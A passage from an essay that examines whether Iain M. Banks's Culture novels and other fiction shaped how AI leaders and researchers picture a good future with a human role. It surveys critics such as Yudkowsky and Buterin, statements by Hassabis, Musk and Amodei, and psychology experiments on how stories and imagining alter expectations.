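Banks, then, thinks life can be very good for people who aren't needed. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) disputes this. He calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science fiction utopias, but thinks the Culture has the same problem as C. S. Lewis's Narnia. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Aslan could have managed without them, and Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without him.

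Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and freedom as the Culture's citizens without any Minds there to "usurp the role of main character", and suspects that many would prefer it. He also thinks charity abroad is an unstable justification for the citizens' lives. They wouldn't need it if their lives were good enough, and if not, it wouldn't help for long, because the Culture could run out of people to rescue. The Minds could do the rescuing faster anyway, so human agents have only "cute little roles". He would rather keep superintelligences out of the areas where people make their own destiny, or create people whose emotions suit them to living beside such minds. He would also like people to grow slowly into greater minds themselves.

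His complaint combines two losses: humans are no longer the main characters of history, and they are no longer needed. Hardly anyone is a main character now. A nurse on a night shift doesn't decide where civilization is going, and she may not mind. But her patients need her, and in the Culture they wouldn't. The loss of being needed is more serious, because it would affect people who never wanted to be important.

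How serious this problem is depends on how many people need to be needed. Gavin Leech, who reported the scores for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, thinks that few do, or at least that few would give up the Culture's comforts for it. The novels seem to support him, since Contact is a very small part of the Culture and most people stay at home. But Banks made up those proportions, so they aren't evidence of what real people would do.

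One reader replied to *Amputation of Destiny* that humans need the Minds to protect them from the sort of people who have always tried to seize power. That may be a good reason to want Minds, but it doesn't give the humans a role, because it doesn't show that the Minds need them.

### Pets and pawns

The blogger Boris the Brave went further in September 2025, in *The Culture novels as a dystopia*. His hobby is "oppositional reading", interpreting a novel against its obvious meaning. He believes what the citizens claim about their society only when events in the books confirm it.

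On this reading, the Culture looks sinister. Its people are strangely alike. Nobody uses the available technology to raise an army of clones, and when the Culture needs somebody ruthless, it has to recruit an outsider. Boris infers that the Minds control the population, perhaps by propaganda but more likely through its genes. He calls Special Circumstances "a sham" because the Minds could make artificial bodies that would do the work better than its human agents. He concludes that the citizens are closer to pets than to independent agents.

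A footnote to the essay rules out explaining things by what the story needs. That is fair in a game of oppositional reading, but the obvious reason for a human spy in a novel is that the novelist wanted to write about one. The New Atlantis also finds hidden cruelties in the books, and explains such oddities partly as the inevitable result of deciding to write novels about the Culture. If that is right, the pattern Boris attributes to a conspiracy comes from which stories Banks chose to tell. His point about the avatars holds either way, because Banks's reasons for writing about human spies don't affect whether a Mind could do the job better.

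Readers disagreed about how bad this was. One commenter on the essay pointed to a centuries-long argument in *Look to Windward* over a huge cable-car project as a sign that the citizens are less uniform than Boris thinks. Another doubted that the reading was contrarian, since Banks's heroes often join Contact because the safety of home bores or troubles them. Elsewhere, a reader accepted that the humans had lost power but defended the arrangement, saying that if his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would let a computer choose the moves. This argument is strong when everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but weaker when the question is what sort of society to have.

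Buterin's reading in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023) is close to this one, but people quoting him should check whose words they are using, because the passage also quotes other critics. Nielsen (2023) reproduces it with its credits in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Buterin himself writes that the Minds seem to be completely in charge and that the humans' "only role in the stories" is to act as their pawns. He quotes Leech's blunter statement that the humans "are not the protagonists". Leech quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the Minds don't need the humans but the humans need to be needed. The three critics had been reading each other, so their agreement counts for less than three independent readings would.

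Leech's statement is also literally untrue, because the books mostly follow human beings. He means that a hero who appears to be doing something large and serious is really working for an AI. A Mind decides the purpose of what the human does.

Buterin draws a lesson about the real world from this. He compares a person giving orders to a superintelligence with an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult slave. The adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. He concludes that a future in which humans are pets would be hard to avoid. ForkLog reports that his preferred remedy is a closer partnership between people and computers, which might begin with brain-computer interfaces.

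Nielsen finds the argument plausible but thinks it reaches its conclusion too quickly. Chess is very competitive and computers are far better at it than people, but humans still run the game and hold the world championship. So people can keep a place they no longer deserve on merit. In chess, they keep it because the championship doesn't admit computers, and a country defending itself might find a similar rule too dangerous.

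### What the novels preserve

The Culture preserves some parts of a human role very well. Its people matter to each other. They have friends, lovers, large households and enough of a social life that not being invited to things works as a punishment. Losing their jobs hasn't left them lonely, though Banks was free to write it that way.

The Culture's people also remain fairly human in body, apart from the improvements. It is harder to judge how human their minds are, since Banks jokes that his humanoids show no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry. The Culture grew out of seven or eight other humanoid species, so its people aren't descended from us.

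People in the Culture keep only a partial understanding of their world. Information is free and education lasts for life, but the most important events can happen without people understanding them. In *Excession* (1996), one group of Minds uses a mysterious alien object to lure another civilization into war, and a second group works against them. The human subplot is about two people making up a quarrel from forty years earlier.

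The same novel shows how little say citizens may have. A vote on going to war means less if some Minds can secretly arrange one. On smaller matters, Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest a detour to see a supernova. Many ships may do more than pretend, but passengers cannot make a ship change course if it is only pretending.

Work that the Culture needs people to do is even rarer, and the best example is probably *The Player of Games* (1988). Special Circumstances sends Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's greatest game players, to compete in the game around which a cruel alien empire has organized itself. The Minds could defeat the empire by force, but many more people would probably die, so Gurgeh is valuable as a skilled opponent who isn't a machine and whom the empire will take seriously. However, he doesn't know the purpose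 of his visit. Readers learn at the end that the drone who blackmailed him into going and the drone who looked after him there were the same machine.

Gurgeh is a citizen of the Culture, but many of the other leading characters aren't, or weren't born as citizens. Horza, in *Consider Phlebas*, fights against the Culture. Djan Seriy Anaplian, in *Matter* (2008), grows up as a princess in a backward kingdom before she joins Special Circumstances. *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M. Banks* (2015), a review of the last Culture novel, notes that the novel and *Surface Detail* (2010) both pair a woman from outside the Culture with a ship's lethal avatar, while a Contact agent does much less than the reader expects.

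The most useful outsider is Cheradenine Zakalwe, the mercenary in *Use of Weapons* (1990). He takes soldiering jobs for the Culture but, as Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism III* observes, declines to settle in it. Leech counts him as one of the few humans with a real part to play, because he will do immoral things that the Minds don't want to do. They need him for his lack of scruples, since they could do these things themselves.

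Banks also invented Zakalwe before the Culture. He told Roberts that he had imagined this ultimate warrior and wanted him on the side of the good guys, so he invented the Culture to employ him. He didn't start with a society of superintelligent machines and conclude that it would need a man like Zakalwe.

Readers who take the Culture as proof that people will keep an important role are relying on its exceptional characters. Banks doesn't say how many human agents Special Circumstances has. If there were a million, they would be one in thirty million citizens, and the typical citizen would be someone who lives on an Orbital, has good friends and a hobby, and doesn't affect the events of the novels.

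## Do the people who build and study AI take their picture of success from fiction?

The heads of several AI companies have publicly praised Banks's Culture novels, but praise alone doesn't show that they got their hopes from him. A chief executive may have enjoyed a novel, been drawn into computing by it as a teenager, or taken a product idea from it. None of this would show what she expects to happen to people. The most relevant remarks connect a story to an expectation about people's place in the world, and there are fewer of them than the press coverage suggests.

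### What technology leaders have said

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) collected many of the remarks in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Some are very weak evidence that fiction shaped the speaker's picture of success. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called Banks "a huge personal favourite", but he was discussing a television version of the Culture novels that Amazon hoped to make. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, picked *The Player of Games* in 2015 for "A Year of Books", a public reading project, which shows little more than curiosity about the book.

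In 2018 Musk described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", which is a statement about his politics. His family office is called Excession, the title of one of Banks's Culture novels, and SpaceX has named some of the floating platforms its rockets land on after ships in another, *The Player of Games*. (Boucher and McAvan mistakenly describe these as rockets named after ships in *Excession*.) The names mostly show affection for the books, since people name boats after things they love.

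His recommendation of the novels in Washington in November 2025 is better evidence, because there he tied them to what he thought was probable. His later comment that humans are unlikely to stay in control also fits Banks's Culture, where AIs are in charge. But he explained that comment with a comparison to chimpanzees, which he could have thought of without the novels.

Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the declared readers of Banks, but the article itself only cites commentators who associate his company with the Culture. Altman has instead talked about the film *Her*. At a conference in September 2023 he called it prophetic about how people would talk to AI, and said it had helped to inspire OpenAI. On 13 May 2024, when the company presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, he posted "her". These remarks are good evidence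 that the film influenced a product, or at least its marketing. We can infer little from them about what Altman expects for people, since the film ends with the assistants abandoning their customers and he was presumably not predicting that.

The fullest statement comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The mathematician Hannah Fry, interviewing him for DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), asked when he had become convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible. By AGI he meant a system that can do the full range of human mental tasks at least as well as people. According to the transcript, DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, he replied that he had been thinking about it since his early teens and had probably read "way too much sci-fi". He named Asimov's *Foundation* novels and the Culture series as formative, and described the Culture books as a space opera set in a universe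 where people have already built AI and live alongside it. Boucher and McAvan also report him calling the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", and cite remarks from 2018 and 2023.

Of all the leaders, Hassabis comes closest to saying that fiction formed his outlook, but he was answering Fry's question about whether AGI could be built. He also credited Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a nonfiction book about minds and patterns, and long conversations with the friends he made video games with. In the same answer, he argued for optimism without drawing on a novel. He said that hunter-gatherers would have found Manhattan and transatlantic flights unimaginable, that human intelligence produced both, and that more intelligence should therefore achieve a great deal more. His argument is a reason to expect impressive achievements, whether humans or AI produce them.

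When interviewers have asked Hassabis about people's place in such a world, he has talked about history and economics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, with perhaps ten times the impact in a tenth of the time. He expects new jobs that nobody can imagine yet, and suggests governments may need to guarantee everyone basic provision. When Fry later asks him how society should be reorganized after AGI, in an unofficial transcript on Versolexis, he mentions universal basic income and a scheme in which residents vote on local spending with credits. He then asks what would happen to purpose, since many people get theirs from providing for their families.

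Hassabis, the most prominent admirer of the Culture novels in AI research, still had no answer in July 2026. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), he listed what "meaning and purpose" will be among the questions that would remain even after the technical problems were solved. He probably would not have done so if the novels had firmly convinced him that people will always have an important part to play. He may have taken the question itself from Banks, whose characters also worry about it.

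### Amodei's warning and his ending

Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), which is about 14,000 words long, is a useful test because he is wary of science fiction but uses it anyway. He makes predictions about physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and government, and work and meaning, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024).

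Amodei gives what he calls "sci-fi baggage" as one reason he had previously said so little about the benefits of AI. He thinks the few people who discuss radical AI futures often do so in too science-fictional a tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, which makes the claims feel unreal. He objects that this tone brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable and how social problems will turn out, not that the technologies are impossible. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about fictional evidence, and Amodei raises it while making a hopeful forecast of his own.

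The title, though, comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which machines watch over people who have given up work and gone back to nature. The essay closes with *The Player of Games*. Amodei writes that the Culture rests on principles similar to those he has laid out. He retells how Gurgeh visits the alien empire and beats the emperor at its game, in which each person's style of play reflects their politics. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, even in a game designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition.

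This is very weak evidence. Banks decided who would win, and a novelist who admired the emperor could have written the opposite ending. The plot also doesn't fit the lesson neatly, since the Culture won partly by blackmailing and deceiving its own player.

But Amodei then gives a reason that doesn't depend on the game. The Culture's values win, he writes, because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". Most people will agree that children shouldn't die of a disease that doctors could prevent. From there it is easy to argue that everybody's children deserve the same protection, and then that people should work together to provide it. He thinks steps like these lead towards the rule of law and democracy. In his view, humanity was already heading that way, and AI could help it get there faster.

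In the essay, he argues that the Culture's values win because people find them hard to argue against, and that AI speeds this up. Boucher and McAvan instead say he thinks the values win because the Culture uses AI to "short-circuit competition and violence", which would make the machines responsible for the victory. A reader can accept or reject the essay's view of moral progress without having heard of Banks. History gives plenty of reasons to doubt that view, but it is an ordinary argument about the real world.

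An editor could also cut the Culture passage without damaging the rest of the essay, because Amodei's predictions about medicine don't depend on it and his argument about work rests on economics. This suggests that he was using the novel as an illustration but doesn't prove it, because an essay that defends a belief may not show how the writer came to hold it. The passage also doesn't show that people would keep a role. Even if fairness and cooperation do win in the end, people may live under good laws and have nothing that anybody needs them to do.

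Amodei used fiction in much the same way when he wrote about the dangers of AI. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilization. She says she would ask how the aliens survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls this essay a sequel to the hopeful one. The scene was a quick way to convey a worry Amodei already had, and he may have used *The Player of Games* in the same way to convey a hope.

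### A ready-made utopia

Some critics think fiction has had a much stronger effect. The novelist Charles Stross argued in 2023 that Silicon Valley's billionaires grew up on classic science fiction and are now trying to make it come true. Boucher and McAvan quote him but don't go as far. They think science fiction has influenced the industry significantly, but that the influence is not "strictly determinative". They describe Banks's novels as "ideological readymades", meaning that the novels offer an existing, prestigious picture of the future that executives can use when they need to explain or justify what they are doing.

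Boucher and McAvan argue that the period before the good future arrives is what most needs justifying. Builders of AI expect it to disrupt white-collar work, severely by some forecasts, and to bring abundance later. A well-loved utopia makes the later period vivid, so the disruption seems worth enduring. Boucher and McAvan think Special Circumstances also appeals because it offers a model of clever people doing wrong for a good end.

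The ready-made theory explains why billionaires take up only part of Banks's vision, and Stross's doesn't. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, and nobody in his utopia has a private fortune. If billionaires had simply absorbed their hopes from him, they should have picked up some of his politics too. Instead they talk about the clever machines and the abundance but not about abolishing private fortunes, so they seem to be picking what suits them.

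The claim about Special Circumstances has less support. Boucher and McAvan argue for it mainly by interpreting the novels, and they don't quote any head of an AI company using Special Circumstances to excuse anything. Much of their most alarming material comes from the political writer Curtis Yarvin, who doesn't run an AI laboratory, and the passages they quote from him aren't about Banks. Musk's choice of company name is weak evidence that he sees himself as a superior intellect beyond current morality.

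They also make a testable prediction that the industry's interest in left-wing science fiction won't last. If executives stop mentioning Banks over the next decade but keep making the same forecasts, the forecasts probably didn't depend on the novels.

A picture from fiction can still shape other people's beliefs, even if it didn't shape those of the person using it. Even if Banks's novels didn't influence Musk's forecast, someone who reads them on his recommendation may take from them a detailed idea of a good future with people in it.

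### Twenty researchers in Britain

Chief executives speak in public with an audience in mind, and they aren't typical of AI researchers. More systematic evidence comes from *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study in which Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practicing AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They combined the answers with existing evidence about scientists and fiction.

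They found six areas in which literature played a role. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of each:

- **Research focus:** a researcher on network technology said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* hadn't supplied his team's ideas, but had made them think about a cooler interface.
- **Career choice:** one interviewee traced her wish to work on robots that think to Asimov's robot stories.
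- **Community:** a major British AI research center named two of its communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them.
- **Communication:** researchers used films like *The Terminator* to explain their work to the public, often by saying how little it resembled the film.
- **Ethical thinking:** one of them found the films of Andrei Tarkovsky useful for thinking about minds, and another learned something about self-awareness from *Madame Bovary*.
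- **Imagining possible societies:** interviewees mentioned the Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's *Mars* trilogy as models of where their research might lead.

The last area is the one that bears on a human role. One of its models for a future without work was the Bloomsbury group, the circle of writers and artists around Virginia Woolf in early twentieth-century London. Unlike the citizens of the Culture, they were real people, and several had enough money to spend their days on books, paintings and each other. Their lives are therefore some evidence of what people do when they don't need a job, but the evidence is limited because they were unusually talented and had other people to cook for them.

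Dillon writes that claims of fiction's direct influence are "very rare" and often turn out to be apocryphal or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a technical magazine, though people often credit his stories with inventing it. In the clearest case she gives of someone trying to build an idea from a novel, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying, without success, to design Clarke's space elevator, a device for hauling things into orbit.

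A pilot study like this can show that fiction influences some researchers, but not how many. Suppose ten of the twenty researchers had said that a novel shaped their picture of the future. Even if Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard had drawn the twenty at random from the whole field, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Interviewing people about their reading also encourages them to think of ways it mattered. A researcher who uses the Culture to imagine a possible society may not think that society likely. Dillon says that the six areas need further testing.

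There is even less evidence about the people who work on alignment. The study covered AI researchers in general, and the best-known statements come from a few individuals, including Amodei and Yudkowsky. Amodei co-wrote an early research agenda in the field, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), before he helped found Anthropic. Yudkowsky's objections to the Culture show that a devoted reader of science fiction can reject the picture of success it offers. Both men write far more than most researchers, and their views may not be typical. Little is known about whether the average alignment researcher has a picture of success, or where any such picture came from.

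### A search for a common target

There have been deliberate attempts to produce a picture of success. In April 2020 the World Economic Forum, the organization behind the annual meeting in Davos, began a project called Positive AI Economic Futures. More than 150 experts took part in its workshops, among them economists, AI researchers and science-fiction writers. The organizers asked what a good future might look like if machines could do most of the work that people are now paid to do. Their 2021 report described six scenarios:

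1. **Shared economic prosperity:** AI makes the world economy many times larger, and taxes and insurance spread the gains widely.
2. **Realigned companies:** large firms develop AI for the benefit of humanity and don't hold too much economic or political power.
3. **Flexible labor markets:** people retrain and find work in new professions.
4. **Human-centric AI:** society decides against too much automation and favors technology that increases the demand for workers.
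5. **Fulfilling jobs:** machines take over the dull and dangerous tasks, and people move into work that they enjoy more.
6. **Civic empowerment and human flourishing:** people no longer need to earn a living, and find satisfaction in volunteering, learning and other unpaid activities.

The participants did not agree on which of these to aim for, or on any other target. If most experts shared a picture of success, from Banks or anywhere else, some agreement might have emerged. The lack of agreement is only a mild reason to doubt that they share one, because a group that size can share a picture of daily life and still disagree about taxes.

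The scenarios also differ on the human role. In three of them, people still do paid work. In one of these, the fourth, people keep their jobs partly because society chooses not to automate them, so those jobs are at least partly reserved roles. The sixth has no paid work and is closest to life on an Orbital. The first two are mainly about who gets the money and power, and would fit almost any account of what people do all day.

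The six scenarios show what the participants hoped for, and those hopes were varied. They shouldn't be counted as six experts' forecasts that people will keep a role. The organizers asked for positive futures, which gave participants a reason to leave out futures in which people don't matter. Novelists have a reason to leave them out too, because they want drama. To learn anything about how probable these futures are, the organizers would have had to ask a different question.

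### Formed by fiction, illustrated by it, or neither

Someone might both love Banks's Culture novels and expect a good AI future with people in it for broadly three reasons. The novels may have formed the expectation. The person may hold it on other grounds and mention the novels as shorthand, as people mention *1984* when they are worried about surveillance. Or the same temperament may lead to both. A cheerful child who likes machines may grow into an adult who reads space opera and is hopeful about AI, even if neither the reading nor the hope causes the other.

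Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, favors something like the first explanation. He told UnHerd that people in technology find it "really hard" to give up the science-fiction fantasies they grew up with. He agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that the myth of the Wild West had played a part too. He said he had seen the last of the real Wild West as a child in rural New Mexico in the 1960s, and that it was miserable, but that the movie version is still appealing. Nobody has yet lived with superintelligent machines, so nobody can correct the fiction about them from experience as Lanier did with the Wild West.

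The blog Continuations offers a rival account of Amodei's essay, in which the numbers and footnotes disguise a much older desire to be ruled by a god. This is a version of the temperament explanation, and it could also account for the appeal of the Minds. But it is very hard to test, because a critic could say the same about almost any hopeful forecast, however good the reasons for it.

More quotations from executives won't settle the matter, because journalists look for leaders who like science fiction and don't write about the reading habits of those who never read it, which leaves few cases for comparison. Boucher and McAvan mention one, Marc Andreessen, an investor who has written very hopefully about AI but prefers Tolkien, whose novels are not known for friendly machines. This one case shows only that a person can be enthusiastic about AI without a taste for Banks.

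A simple survey wouldn't be enough either, because a difference between readers and non-readers could have several explanations. A survey might find, to use invented numbers, that 70% of people who have read the Culture novels expect humans to keep an important role alongside superintelligent machines, compared with 50% of people who haven't. The novels may have caused the difference. But people who already had that expectation may have sought out books that matched it, or optimists may be more likely both to read the novels and to expect a good future.

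To separate the influence of fiction from that of temperament, a researcher could compare readers and non-readers who were equally optimistic and equally keen on computers at fifteen. If the gap in their expectations disappeared, temperament would be the likely cause. If it remained, she would need to know whether the expectation came before or after the reading. Hassabis read Banks's novels young, so they may have formed his views, but he was also a chess prodigy who was writing games professionally in his teens. Without school essays or old letters, it is hard to say what he would have believed if he had never read them.

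A forecast that shares an odd, hard-to-justify detail with a novel is also stronger evidence of borrowing than one that shares a reasonable conclusion. Musk's forecast of abundance and optional work could have come from reasoning about technology alone. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930, decades before the Culture novels, that technology would cut the working week to fifteen hours. Space travel is a better candidate for borrowing. Fortune (2025) reported that Hassabis's best case includes exploring the galaxy as well as "radical abundance", but aligned AI gives people no obvious reason to make the trip themselves when machines could do it more cheaply and send back pictures. Still, space travel features in so much fiction, and in so much serious writing by engineers, that it doesn't point to any particular novel.

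On present evidence, fiction has probably helped draw some people into AI, and it has given at least one company an idea for a product. Amodei's essay fits the shorthand explanation best, because he gives separate reasons for nearly everything he predicts. Musk could fit any of the three. The case that fiction formed anyone's belief in a lasting human role is much weaker, partly because few of these people have clearly said they hold that belief. One easy way to learn more would be to ask them to defend the belief without mentioning a story. Someone who used the Culture as shorthand should be able to do this about as confidently as before, while someone who relied on the novels might have little to say.

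## Does reading or watching a story change what people expect?

We can't test how reading the Culture novels as a teenager affected Demis Hassabis, but psychologists can test how stories affect groups of people. They give a story to one group and something else to another, then compare what the two groups believe. Few of these experiments have involved stories about kind machines, but others have covered elections, diseases, murders and general knowledge such as the capital of Kentucky. Some of the results are relevant to how a novel could make a future seem more likely.

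### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but imagining it did not affect their predictions of the team's record.

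Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, since an outcome people have just imagined comes to mind easily. If he was right, a novel could make a future seem more likely without giving any reason to expect it.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found something similar in 1982 with events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. The researchers also asked some homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and gave others only a description of its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. This effect is large, but it concerns purchases rather than predictions.

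The most relevant result for friendly AI may be that trying to imagine something hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about vaguer ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, but those who tried to imagine the vaguer ones thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

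If this effect carries over to AI, what fiction leaves out could matter as much as what it includes. Someone trying to picture a world where machines run everything well and nobody needs anybody's work may soon get stuck, because few novels have shown her how people there spend their days. She may then take her difficulty as a sign that such a world is unlikely. But imagining a sore liver is very different from imagining a civilization, and nobody seems to have tried the experiment with AI futures that keep a human role and ones that don't.

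Fans also return to the same fictional worlds many times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine meetings with people they knew, in places they knew, for 12.5 seconds each. On the day of the test, the students imagined some events once and others four times, then rated how plausible they were on a five-point scale. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant events and from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant ones, but had no clear effect on neutral events. The emotional events initially seemed less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition only raised them to the same level, so it may have reduced the students' doubts without making them confident.

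More recent experiments, however, found that imagining a threat did not change how people rated its risk. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, had some of their 277 participants imagine sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire. Others thought about terrorism in general terms, imagined a similar attack in the past, or went straight to the questions. All four groups rated the risk of future attacks about the same. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, studied floods and extreme temperatures with 170 participants and again found that imagining a personal experience had no effect on perceived risk. They registered their hypotheses for both papers before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a predicted one.

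These studies were not direct repeats of the older experiments, and they asked a different question. In the climate study, participants were asked how risky it would be if they experienced more floods. That wording assumes the floods happen, so it mostly measures how bad people think they would be. The one earlier climate study that Bø and Wolff knew of asked about probability instead, and found an effect. The idea that imagining something makes it seem more likely is therefore still reasonable, but less secure than the older experiments suggest.

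In a pilot survey of tourists for the 2020 study, how easily people could imagine a climate event correlated at 0.44 with how likely they thought it was. Imagining the events may have made them seem likelier, or people may find it easier to imagine what they already expect. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) also report that people believe more in an imagined event when it fits what they know about their own lives. Nobody has yet lived with a superintelligent machine, so a vivid novel about one might have more effect on what people expect.

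### What readers pick up from a story

All of this concerns people imagining things when a psychologist asks them to. Readers of fiction have extra protection because they know somebody made the story up, but this knowledge protects them less than one might hope.

*Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false. For example, an art thief in a story might pass through Louisville, "the capital of Kentucky", when the capital is Frankfort. On a later general knowledge test, readers drew on the stories for their answers, repeating errors as well as correct facts. Reading the stories more than once increased the effect.

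Readers knew they were using the stories. Yet reading a claim in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was false and few people would have come up with it on their own. Interviewing AI researchers about their reading may therefore not reveal where they got their hopes, since a person who took a belief from a novel at fifteen could sincerely say she had always thought so.

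It is also hard to stop people from learning these errors. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that stories might contain mistakes did not make them rely on the stories any less. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed a mistake reduced the errors they learned but did not eliminate them. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), readers picked up errors as readily on questions they had earlier answered correctly, with full confidence, as on questions they had got wrong. Marsh, Balota and Roediger found in *Learning facts from fiction* that healthy older adults picked up errors too. That people learn errors from stories is the best-replicated finding about fiction in this section, although Elizabeth Marsh co-wrote all four papers.

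It is fairly sensible to trust a novel on a fact like the capital of Kentucky, because novelists usually get such facts right. Readers don't necessarily believe the plot as well, and nobody in these experiments came away thinking that the art thief existed. It is unclear whether people treat a lasting human role in a story about AI as invented plot, like the thief, or as background fact, like the state capital. Viewers know that Captain Kirk saving his ship is plot. But the ship having a human captain at all, despite its brilliant computer, is part of the setting, and viewers may absorb that without much thought.

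### Absorption and persuasion

Green and Brock studied beliefs closer to a story's theme in "The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives" (2000). Transportation is their term for being absorbed in a story, when a reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing their surroundings. In their first experiment, 97 people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fitted the story, such as the belief that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Labeling a story as fact or fiction made little difference.

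Agreement could cause absorption rather than the reverse, since somebody who already fears psychiatric patients may find the story more gripping. To address this, Green and Brock gave some readers in their last experiment instructions that made it harder to get absorbed. Those readers also agreed less with the story. This is better evidence that absorption causes agreement, though the instructions may have changed other things about how people read.

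Braddock and Dillard pooled many such experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. Across 37 comparisons with 7,376 participants, the correlation between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it was 0.17. If beliefs follow a bell curve, exposure would move an average person from the middle of the unexposed group to about its 63rd percentile. Stories therefore seem to have a modest persuasive effect. The true effect may be smaller still if researchers found it easier to publish successful experiments. The evidence on whether fiction persuades as well as true stories was mixed.

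Many of the stories in this research also had a message, often about health, and the researchers usually asked about it soon afterwards. Banks wasn't trying to convince people that they would be needed in the age of AI. A reader could finish *The Player of Games* with warmer feelings about intelligent machines and still expect the same future as before.

### Why detail can make a future seem likelier

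Multiplying the chances of a story's details shows that a detailed future is less likely than a vague one. The conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, may explain why readers so often feel the opposite. It is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens.

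In their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Other psychologists have repeated this result many times. Fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Some people may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

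Misreading is a weaker explanation for the results of a 1982 experiment with 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was about 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was about 0.47%. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though the second event requires the first as well as an invasion. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have misread it by comparing it with the other.

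The invasion gives a reason for the break, and a novelist can likewise give a reason for people to keep a role. Readers may doubt that aligned AI would leave most adults with needed work. The idea sounds more plausible if patients refuse to confide in machines, so every town employs hundreds of human listeners, including a former accountant who has never been happier. Each added detail makes the scene easier to believe, even though it lowers the chance that the whole scene will come true.

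A reader who had never thought about what patients want may have learned something from this story, and could reasonably raise her estimate that people will have work that is needed. She would be wrong only if she thought the town with the listeners was more likely than needed work of any kind. In practice, it is probably hard to raise the estimate without also making that mistake.

### Experiments with robots and AI

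There is little direct evidence about stories with machines in them, and most of it concerns attitudes. Mara and Appel's "Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots" (2015) reports a field experiment in which 75 people met an android called Telenoid. Some first read a short science-fiction story about it, while others read an information leaflet or nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie, but finding a robot less eerie doesn't necessarily change what someone expects about who will have a job in the future.

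Surveys have linked films about robots and AI to both more and less favorable attitudes toward these technologies. In "The Hollywood Robot Syndrome" (2016), Sundar, Waddell and Jung found that among 379 older adults, those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. Young and Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Both results are correlations, so they may partly reflect which films people chose to watch. Neither survey measured what respondents expected people to do in a world with aligned AI.

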